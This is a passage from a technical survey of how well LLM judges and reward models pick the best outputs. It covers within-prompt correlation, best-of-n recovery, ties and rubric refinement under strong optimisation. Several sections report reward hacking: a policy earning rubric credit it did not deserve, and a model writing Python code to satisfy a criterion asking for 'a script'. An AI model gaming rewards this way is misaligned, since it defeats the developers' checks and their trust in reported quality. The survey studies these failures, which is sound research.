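Agreement can also fall when outputs score near the bottom of the scale. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o graded several models' answers to questions from Japan's national school tests. Across models, its grades had a correlation of 0.90 with human grades in science but about zero in Japanese. The Japanese test had only four open-ended questions. Human graders gave the models about a quarter of the marks on these, and GPT-4o gave some models none.

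One response to a ceiling is to stop trying to make fine distinctions above it. A new task at WMT (2026) is only to judge whether a translation is free of errors and so could be published without further checks. This is a useful test for a filter, but a reward that passes it perfectly might still be unable to rank two error-free translations.

Scores that bunch together harm selection less than tied scores do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges graded school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this gap arises because the essays were sorted by their human marks, and the highest marks are partly luck. But compressing the scale doesn't change the order of the essays, so best-of-n would still pick the same one.

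True misordering is the only one of the three that makes stronger selection harmful. Among the good outputs, the average human rating stays flat or falls as the metric's score rises, and the correlation drops by more than the formula predicts. More careful human ratings don't remove the problem, and the overrated outputs often have something in common. For example, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEMBA-MQM, the metric that did best among good translations, often scored GPT-4's own translations as error-free when human annotators had marked errors in them. A developer who used it to choose among translations from several systems would therefore tend to pick GPT-4's even when a better one was available.

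## Differences between prompts and differences within a prompt

A score can agree with human judgement across a dataset but not among the outputs a developer has to choose from. One reason is that those outputs may span a narrow range of quality. Another is that some prompts are harder than others. Most models answer a simple factual question well and a tricky legal question badly, so a score can track quality over thousands of answers just by reflecting how hard each question is. Information about difficulty doesn't help a developer choose among several answers to the same question.

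### Splitting a score in two

The score s of any output is the average score for its prompt plus the output's own deviation from that average. True quality q splits in the same way:

s = prompt average of s + deviation of s

q = prompt average of q + deviation of q

Best-of-n depends only on the deviations, because all the candidates share one prompt average. Adding 20 points to every answer to a question changes no pick. The correlation over a whole dataset mixes both parts. If every prompt has the same number of outputs,

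r_overall = r_between · √(B_s · B_q) + r_within · √(W_s · W_q)

Here r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages, and r_within, the within-prompt correlation, is the correlation between deviations from those averages. B is the share of variance in scores and in quality that lies between prompts, and W is the remaining share. When most of the variance lies between prompts, r_within has little effect on the total correlation.

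Suppose there are two easy prompts and two hard ones, each with two answers, and two scorers, C and D.

| Prompt | True quality | Scorer C | Scorer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 9 and 7 | 7 and 9 | 6 and 4 |
| Easy 2 | 8 and 6 | 6 and 8 | 6 and 4 |
| Hard 1 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Hard 2 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 6 and 4 |

C's overall correlation with true quality is 0.73 and D's is 0.37, but C picks the worse answer to every prompt and D picks the better one. C's picks have an average quality of 4, D's have 6, and random picks would have 5.

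Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures selection by its recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a scorer's picks achieve:

recovery = (quality of picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best outputs − quality of random picks)

Recovery is −100% for C and 100% for D. Landesberg shows that an overall correlation anywhere between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%. The within-prompt correlation, r_within, is much more informative, because recovery equals r_within for every n if the normal model from the previous section holds within each prompt.

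### A metric that never reads the translation

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model to predict human ratings of translations from the source sentence alone. Its scores reflect only how hard the prompt is. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it is useless for choosing among them.

They then added it to the metrics from the 2023 round of WMT. When they pooled all the Chinese-to-English translations, it ranked fourth by correlation with human ratings, ahead of COMET and GEMBA-MQM. When they instead calculated the correlation separately for each source sentence and averaged the results, it fell to last, and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first.

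Metrics trained on human ratings may have learned the same shortcut. Scores from XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the top metrics in the pooled ranking, correlated at 0.75 with the source-only scorer's but only at 0.65 with human ratings. Some of the resemblance between the two metrics probably comes from their similar designs and training data.

WMT has made this choice differently over the years. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the organisers traditionally grouped translations by source sentence, pooled them in 2021, and used both methods in 2022. They returned to pooling in 2023. Some newer tests of LLM judges, including *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), group by prompt.

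### Picking the best of four answers

Landesberg measured how much this matters for selection, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. Each prompt had four answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different standing instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. An LLM judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The dataset also included a reference score for each answer, which stood in for true quality.

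The judge's overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but its within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Its picks had a recovery of 21.0%. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula, agreement about prompt averages therefore contributes about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about individual answers only 0.06. A judge that couldn't tell apart any two answers to the same prompt would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

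A test can still be easy after the prompt averages are removed. The dataset included a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%. When the judge gave different scores to a bad answer and a normal one, it ranked them correctly 98.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for two normal answers. Restriction of range therefore affects comparisons within a prompt too, and a test whose candidates are easy to tell apart overstates how well a judge will choose among similar ones.

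### Ties from coarse scores

The judge could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 of them. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal scores, compared with 16% for the reference scores. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for first place, so the choice among them had to be random. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four tie, a random pick has an average quality of about 0.74.

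*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) found similar bunching in a small public sample of related data, where 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most ties occurred in close comparisons. The judge gave both answers the same score in 12 of the 14 pairs written by a single model, but in only 2 of the 20 pairs where one answer was deliberately bad.

A tie does no harm when the two answers are equally good. But in a sample of 7,000 pairs from Landesberg's data, one answer had a higher reference score in nearly nine out of ten tied pairs, although some of those differences may be noise.

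To check whether coarse scores explained the poor selection, Landesberg rounded the judge's scores to 20 levels, and recovery stayed at 20.7% on the prompts tested. But the scores already had only about 20 levels, so we can't tell from this test how finer scores would perform. A simulation that started with continuous scores is more informative. Rounding them to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels reduced it to 40.8%. Twenty levels therefore seem to be enough if the scores are spread across them, but the real judge put most answers on a few levels.

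Breaking the ties did not help much either. In a pilot on 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct picks rose by only three percentage points. Ties are only part of the problem, because the judge also got about a third of pairs wrong when its scores differed.

Recalibrating the scores can hide this weakness. Landesberg fitted increasing curves to convert five judges' scores to the reference scale. This raised the judges' overall correlations by an average of 23% but left recovery almost unchanged, because an increasing curve keeps the answers in the same order.

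### Scoring separately or comparing directly

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when it compares them directly. In Landesberg's test on the 7,000 pairs, switching from separate scores to direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, and 78.5% of those winners were correct.

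The improvement is large, but choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in stricter tests, where the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate scores on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% and 79.8% respectively on 40 prompts. Direct comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. Another test on four answers favoured direct comparison, by 51.3% to 20.7%, but hardly any of its prompts had all six comparisons.

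It is also uncertain which model produced the separate scores in the main study. The data appear to come from Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. Several details suggest that the main study's judge was GPT-4.1 nano as well:

- Landesberg reports running GPT-5 at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, but the earlier paper describes this setting as unavailable for GPT-5.
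- GPT-5's separate scores achieved a recovery of 79.8% in the 40-prompt test, far above the 21.0% in the main study.
- When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1 nano against a stronger model's scores, its overall and within-prompt correlations were 0.49 and 0.29, very close to the main study's 0.47 and 0.27.

If so, the 7,000-pair test compared a weak judge's separate scores with a strong judge's direct comparisons, and much of the improvement may have come from the stronger judge. The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation would remain regardless of which model produced the scores.

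Direct comparison can also break some ties more or less at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges scored pairs of answers almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. When the judges had to name a winner, their choice often changed from one run to the next on many questions where the scores barely differed.

### Other judges and other data

Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts.

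| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the overall correlation was higher than both the within-prompt correlation and recovery. But it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, so no two judges changed places the way C and D do. The within-prompt correlation matched recovery's order slightly less well, because it placed GPT-4.1-mini above Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who chose among these judges by overall correlation would have found the best selector, though five judges are too few to show that this holds generally.

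The gap between the two correlations depends on how much of the variance lies within prompts. On 512 mathematics problems with answers that were either right or wrong, 70% of the variance in correctness lay within prompts, and the correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. When a single model wrote all four answers, as is usual in best-of-n, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.29, and recovery was only 2.2%. However, this test covered just 24 prompts.

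Other judges have been much more useful for selection. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), LLM judges chose among answers that one model had written to the same question. Their picks beat a single answer by an average of 7.8 points at n = 4 and 17.2 points at n = 40. The gain grew by a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.1 that the normal model predicts, so there was no sign that these judges failed among the highest-scoring answers. Another language model, from the same family as one of the two judges, graded the picks and may have shared some of that judge's errors.

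Landesberg studied only selection by fixed judges, with no training, so the study does not show how weak within-prompt agreement affects a model that learns from the scores. The main analysis also takes the reference scores as given. If GPT-5 produced them, recovery measures agreement with a stronger model, which may differ from agreement with people.

### When the overall number is the right one

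Landesberg considers overall agreement a suitable measure for comparing whole systems over many prompts, since random errors on individual answers largely cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4.1 nano's average scores ordered 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly, although four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad system.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar contrast when it compared five LLM judges with human votes. On individual verdicts, the median kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.217. When the judges' verdicts were used to rank nine systems, the median Kendall's tau was 0.667, meaning that 30 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the same order as in the human ranking. This was still below the study's preset threshold of 0.8, and one judge reached only 0.167.

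Averaging cannot remove an error that favours the same system on every prompt, such as a judge's preference for long answers. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *JuStRank* that judges used to rank systems need separate validation, because tests on individual answers don't account for which system wrote them.

If all the systems answer the same prompts, the prompt averages cancel in this comparison too, and the most direct check is whether the systems' average scores agree with their average quality. The correlation over all answers matters more when someone has to compare scores across prompts, for example when two systems have answered different questions, or when a company sends its lowest-scoring answers to human reviewers. Knowing which questions are hard helps with such comparisons, and scorer C would work well for them.

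## Why errors about the best outputs cost most under strong optimisation

Training against a reward makes the highest-scoring outputs more likely. The harder a developer trains, the more the result depends on whether those scores are accurate. Zhang and colleagues stated this as a theorem and concluded that a reward mainly needs to be accurate about the best outputs. Under their formula, that conclusion holds only when optimisation pressure is strong, and giving very poor outputs top scores can do even more damage than misjudging the best ones.

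### How training weights the outputs

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of any output a relative to another output b are

π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

Suppose the starting model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a tenth of its outputs score above 0.9. These outputs make up 15% of what the trained model writes at β = 1, 63% at β = 0.1, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.01. When β is small, the exact score of an output below 0.9 therefore makes almost no difference.

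*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a rare output can quickly become common once its advantage in reward outweighs its low starting probability. If an output starts out 10,000 times less likely than a rival but earns 0.1 more reward, it overtakes the rival when 0.1/β exceeds log 10,000 (about 9.2), which means β is below about 0.011. Training can therefore bring out excellent answers that a model almost never gave before, but it raises a bad answer just as fast if the reward overrates it by the same amount.

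### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the starting model's outputs is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because quality can be measured as a percentile. On this scale, an output with quality 0.9 is better than 90% of what the starting model writes for the same prompt, and a trained model's average quality is its win rate against the starting model.

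They also assume that the proxy score is a function f of true quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same score. Finally, f must preserve the distribution, which means that the proxy scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy can misorder outputs, but it can't stretch or compress the scale.

Under these assumptions, the KL divergence of the optimal policy depends only on β:

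KL = [(1/β − 1)·exp(1/β) + 1] / [exp(1/β) − 1] − log[β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

For small β this is very close to log(1/β) − 1. The average true quality is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the outputs to which the proxy gives score u. The formula averages this quality over all scores, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. Since the KL divergence is the same for every proxy of this kind, we can compare good and bad proxies at equal optimisation pressure.

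### Two faulty proxies

A proxy that ranks outputs correctly, except that it reverses the order within the best tenth, has a pairwise accuracy of 99%, because two random outputs both fall in that tenth only 1% of the time. Another proxy ranks the best tenth correctly and above everything else, but reverses the order within the remaining nine tenths. Its pairwise accuracy is only 19%. These proxies are continuous versions of scorers A and B from the worked example with ten summaries.

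The table gives the average true quality that training reaches under each proxy. The starting model's average is 0.5.

| β | KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Top tenth reversed | Bottom nine tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.453 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.642 |
| 0.033 | 2.40 | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 |

At 1.30 nats, reversing the top tenth causes a loss of only 0.01, compared with 0.26 for reversing the rest. At 3.61 nats, reversing the top tenth causes a loss of 0.08, and reversing the rest causes almost none. The two proxies are equally good at about 2.4 nats. When there are no ties, best-of-n moves the distribution by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, so 1.30, 2.4 and 3.61 nats are roughly equivalent to choosing the best of 9, 29 and 100 outputs, respectively.

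Reversing the top tenth also produces overoptimisation. True quality peaks at about 0.925 near 2.3 nats and then declines towards 0.9, while the proxy score keeps rising towards 1. In the limit of very strong optimisation, true quality approaches f⁻¹(1), the quality of the output with the highest score. An error confined to the top tenth can therefore never lower true quality by more than 0.1. For the win rate to collapse, as Zhang and colleagues describe, the proxy must be wrong about a larger share of the top outputs. Reversing the top half, for example, eventually brings true quality back down to 0.5.

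Under weak optimisation, training on a reward that reverses the ranking of the bottom nine tenths is worse than not training at all. Average quality falls from 0.5 to about 0.45 and doesn't recover to 0.5 until the KL divergence reaches about 0.7 nats. But a developer who could train all the way to the optimum at β = 0.01 would have a nearly perfect model, though we can't calculate from the formula how long that would take.

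Ranking more of the best outputs correctly removes most of this problem. Zhang and colleagues find that a proxy is close to optimal once it ranks roughly the best 40% of outputs correctly, even if it reverses the rest. The formula gives such a proxy 0.893 at 1.30 nats, compared with 0.900 for a perfect one.

### When a poor output gets a top score

The weights in the formula depend on an output's score, and only indirectly on its quality. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, ranking the best outputs accurately is enough because the proxies that do so also score poor outputs lower.

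Suppose a proxy ranks 99% of outputs in perfect order but gives the worst 1% the highest scores. Its pairwise accuracy is 98%. Under this proxy, true quality peaks at about 0.81 and falls to 0.37 at β = 0.01, far below the 0.91 that training reaches when the top tenth is reversed. Every pair the proxy misorders includes one of the worst outputs, so it still ranks excellent outputs above good ones.

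Mistakes about poor outputs do little harm if those outputs still score low. A proxy that reverses the bottom half misorders a quarter of all pairs, but the resulting loss never exceeds about 0.02 at any level of pressure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves a related result for policy-gradient training. An output whose proxy score is below the starting model's average generally doesn't gain probability, so an error in that score usually makes no difference. The error does matter, however, if the underrated output was one of the best available, and a low-scoring output can still gain probability if the model represents it much like some high-scoring ones. Reversing the bottom nine tenths is so harmful early on because it gives above-average scores to the worst 40% of outputs.

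The exponential weighting therefore supports the claim that, under strong optimisation, a reward must be accurate about the outputs it scores highest. This claim differs slightly from the strong form and requires the reward both to rank the best outputs well and to score bad outputs below them.

### When equally good outputs get different scores

Real rewards also break the assumption that quality alone determines the score. Of two equally good answers, one may score higher because it is longer or contains a phrase that happens to raise the score. If the difference is 0.05, training multiplies the probability of the overrated answer relative to the other by 1.6 at β = 0.1, and by 148 at β = 0.01.

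Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, extended the argument to cover such errors. They treat the reward as true quality q plus an error Δ, which can be different for every output and can change during training. Each training step multiplies an output's probability by exp(η·r), where η is the step size. After T steps,

log [π_T(a) / π_T(b)] = log [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] + Σ η·[q(a) − q(b)] + Σ η·[Δ(a) − Δ(b)]

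Suppose answer a is better than answer b by 0.10 and starts out ten times as likely, but the reward overrates b by 0.15. With η = 1, each step lowers the log of the ratio of a's probability to b's by 0.05, and b becomes the likelier answer after about 46 steps. If the developer had corrected the error after 20 steps, a would still have been almost four times as likely as b. A small error that persists can therefore change which answer is likelier, and correcting the reward during training can prevent this.

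The equation holds for any pair of outputs, good or bad. High-scoring outputs matter most only because low-scoring ones soon lose almost all their probability. Li, Song and colleagues define the high-reward region by the current score, so their version of the argument also covers poor outputs with high scores.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such errors occur. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. A second model checked each answer against the criteria, and three stronger models later repeated the check. At the start of training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini, acting as the checker, had newly credited. By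 the end, they rejected 65%.

Across all the runs, about a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several requirements, and the answer met only some of them. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. With a more accurate checker, the share of new medical credits that were rejected didn't grow, staying between 15% and 21%.

### Refining rubrics with better answers

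A developer needs examples of the best outputs to build a reward that is accurate for them, but such examples are rare by definition. Only one in 10,000 random pairs of outputs from a model has both outputs in that model's top 1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore took examples from stronger models.

Using a stronger model's answers didn't help an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. On health questions, training against a reward model fitted to pairs of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% when the pairs came from the model being trained. Mixing both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on a medical benchmark unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's answers. A rubric is less likely to capture these features, because it scores answers only on stated criteria.

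The method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. GPT-4.1 then reads two answers from a stronger model and adds or rewrites criteria to capture what distinguishes them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20, although only one said that the patient needed urgent imaging. The refined rubric included this as a criterion, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

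Zhang and colleagues compared "good" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also repeated the refinement four times, each time using the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. In the most elaborate version, they chose the two from 16 answers by various frontier models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each rubric with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards.

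Each win rate in the table is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. The last two columns show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from the untrained base model.

| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
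|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

The most useful comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because everything else was the same. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on high-reward answers and slightly less accurate on low-reward ones, and the model trained with that rubric did better in all three domains. The rubrics with four pairs did better still, but they had also gone through more rounds of refinement.

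Results from longer training also fit the theory. On health and finance questions, models trained with the initial rubric, or with one refined only once, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained with the most refined rubrics declined much later.

The initial rubrics were a weak baseline, though. Training the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a win rate of 35.9% on general prompts, better than training with the initial rubrics and nearly as good as training with rubrics refined using one great pair.

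### What the accuracy figures can show

Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so the accuracies on high-reward pairs, which are all below 50%, don't show that the rubrics did worse than guessing. Rubrics often produce ties because two good answers can meet the same criteria. If a rubric ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 60% of the others, its reported accuracy is 42%.

Accuracy on these pairs can therefore rise without any improvement in judgement. A new criterion that split ties at random would get half of them right, which would raise the reported accuracy without giving training any useful information. Reporting ties separately would show how much of the improvement from 40.3% to 49.2% came from better judgement.

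The rubric built from four great pairs was the most accurate on high-reward pairs, but the one built from diverse pairs gave the highest win rate after training in every domain. Apart from swapping these two, accuracy on high-reward pairs ranks the five rubrics in the same order as their win rates. Accuracy on low-reward pairs does equally well, swapping only the rubrics built from one good pair and one great pair. With 1,000 prompts, both swaps are small enough to be chance. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that accuracy on high-reward pairs predicts training results better than accuracy on low-reward pairs.

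The experiment also differs from the theorem in where the top outputs come from. The theorem considers the best outputs the starting model can write, whereas the high-reward pairs in the experiment came from a stronger model. The trained models came closer to that level, but the reward did not have to compare such outputs early in training.

### One model as teacher and judge

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final answers, so that disagreements between two models wouldn't obscure the differences between rubrics. The win rates therefore measure how well each rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's.

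One check used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 0.300 when trained with the initial rubric and 0.351 when trained with the most refined one. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it may miss the same faults as a rubric used in training.

This happened in one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, even with the more accurate checker. The model's HealthBench score rose until the end of training. Three frontier models judging with the training rubrics chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without rubrics, judges from the same panel chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and 9% to being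 correct or avoiding unwanted content.

Zhang and colleagues didn't find the same reversal. GPT-4.1 judged the final answers without a rubric and still preferred the models trained on refined rubrics. However, they started from a base model, while Mahmoud and colleagues started from one already trained as an assistant, so the base model probably had more room for improvement.

### Rubrics that change during training

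As a model improves, its highest-scoring outputs change, and a rubric that could separate the best outputs at the start of training may not separate the later ones. Li, Song and colleagues therefore revised the rubrics throughout training. At each step, an LLM judge compared the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with an answer from GPT-4.1. If the highest-scoring answer had exploited a loophole in the rubric, the judge closed it. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the model wrote Python code, which satisfied a criterion that only required "a script". If there was no loophole, the judge added or sharpened a criterion based on the most important difference between the two answers.

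With fixed rubrics, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1 peaked around step 100 and then fell. With rubrics revised by both sharpening and closing loopholes, the win rate averaged 24% at step 100, 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300 over three runs. Sharpening alone raised it quickly, but it fell after about step 200. Closing loopholes alone kept it fairly stable but lower. We would expect this pattern if a reward has to both rank the best outputs and keep bad outputs from scoring as highly as the best.

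Gemini 3 Pro judged the comparisons behind these win rates and didn't score answers during training, so the result depends less on a single model's preferences. The win rate against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which also wasn't used in training, rose from 16% to 69%. But Li, Song and colleagues didn't test the same revisions on average-scoring answers, so some of the benefit may have come from updating the rubrics at all, or from the comparison with GPT-4.1's answers.

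### Judges that rate model writing above expert writing

Frontier models can also be unreliable judges of the best outputs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section, such as the introduction, from well-written research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals. When they chose the better section directly, they preferred the model-written version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and judge. When they scored both versions with rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the model-written version scored higher every time.

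This counts as an error only if the originals were better, which Li, Jin and colleagues assumed because they had selected the papers for quality. The rubrics suggest that the judges were wrong. The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so sections that summarised the whole paper scored higher and experts lost marks for leaving things out.

Li, Jin and colleagues then had another model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, so that expert sections would score higher than model-written ones. On the held-out papers, of which there were only five, expert sections trailed by an average of 4.2 points before the revisions and led by an average of 2.76 after them. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.6, the human lead was 1.39 points for the best-written papers and 0.37 for the worst-written, so the revised rubrics seem to measure more than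 whether a person wrote the text.

They trained Qwen3.5-27B against the revised rubrics and again found that the rubrics had to keep changing. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the first round of training raised the model's score on the first set of rubrics from 8.1 to 11.0. The same training lowered its score from 10.4 to 7.0 on a second set, designed to expose the trained model's remaining weaknesses. A second round of training brought that score back to 10.4.

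In blind comparisons on papers they had written themselves, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For story continuations, the result was 19 to 1. These tests were small and run by the people who developed the method. There was also no comparison with a model trained on the standard rubrics, so we can't tell how much the revised ones helped.

Even the revised rubrics missed some changes in style. In the stories, the trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 for the human authors and 13 for the untrained model. Adding a reward for matching human sentence length and similar features brought the average down to 20 words without changing the rubric score.

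The rubric scores also depended on the model applying the rubrics. With the revised rubrics, stronger judges scored human stories and Wikipedia articles above those written by the model Muse Spark 1.1, but Qwen3.5-27B scored the human texts lower. Training on Wikipedia articles raised Qwen3.5-27B's own score only from 2.7 to 4.0. Li, Jin and colleagues attribute this limited gain partly to the training judge, a larger Qwen model that was still too weak for the task.

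## How the spread of rewards sets the speed of learning

A ranking shows which of two outputs is better, but not by how much. If all the gaps between a reward's scores shrink but the order stays the same, its pairwise accuracy and rank correlation don't change. Best-of-n also returns the same outputs, because it depends only on the order. Policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps, so a model learns very slowly from a reward that gives nearly equal scores to everything the model is likely to write.

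Reward variance measures how widely a reward spreads the likely outputs for a prompt:

Var(r) = average of [r(x, y) − average reward]² = ½ · average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

Here y and y′ are independent outputs from the policy. An output that the policy almost never produces adds little to the variance, even if its reward is far from the other rewards.

### The same ranking with smaller gaps

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time, and the answers have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The table compares three rewards.

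| Reward | Scores, worst to best answer | Pairwise accuracy | Reward variance | Initial gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0, 0.5, 1 | 100% | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Compressed | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 100% | 0.00007 | 0.0011 |
| Swapped | 0.5, 0, 1 | 67% | 0.167 | 0.028 |

The last column assumes the simplest kind of policy, a tabular one. It has one adjustable number per answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Policy-gradient training changes each number in proportion to

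probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

For the best answer, this is 0.167 under the wide reward and 0.0033 under the compressed one. Average true quality therefore rises 50 times more slowly at first under the compressed reward, although both rewards rank the answers perfectly. It rises 25 times more slowly than under the swapped reward, which puts one pair in three in the wrong order.

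Multiplying the compressed scores by 50 would restore the gaps. With a KL penalty, this has the same effect as dividing β by 50, so the size of the gaps affects the final policy as well as the speed of learning. At β = 0.1, the wide reward eventually multiplies the best answer's odds against the middle one by 148, while the compressed reward multiplies them by only 1.1.

### Why nearly equal rewards slow training down

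For any policy, the gradient is an average over outputs of (reward − average reward) × the direction that makes the output more likely. If every likely output has close to the average reward, every term is small. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, state this as a bound:

size of the gradient ≤ √Var(r) · C

where C depends on how strongly the outputs' probabilities respond to changes in the model's weights.

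They also measured the effect while training language models to act as agents. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and split each update into two parts, one from the reward and one from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs. The reward part grew steadily with reward variance, but the other part was the same size in every group, so it dominated the updates on low-variance prompts. The models then drifted towards stock reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the prompt. Keeping only the prompts with the highest variance at each step reduced this problem and improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

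A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, rules this out by showing that the gradient's own rate of change is small too. Let t be the training time needed to raise average true quality on a prompt by a chosen amount γ. The first of the paper's three main theorems is that

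t ≥ constant · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy. The constant depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and the network's sensitivity to its weights, but not on the reward's accuracy.

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time 10 times longer. The actual slowdown can be greater. For tabular policies the exponent is −1/2, so the compressed reward, with 2,500 times less variance than the wide one, has a minimum time 50 times longer. The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up the rewards also scales up the noise in these estimates, and in their preliminary experiments such scaling didn't change the overall pattern.

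### A perfect ranking can teach arbitrarily slowly

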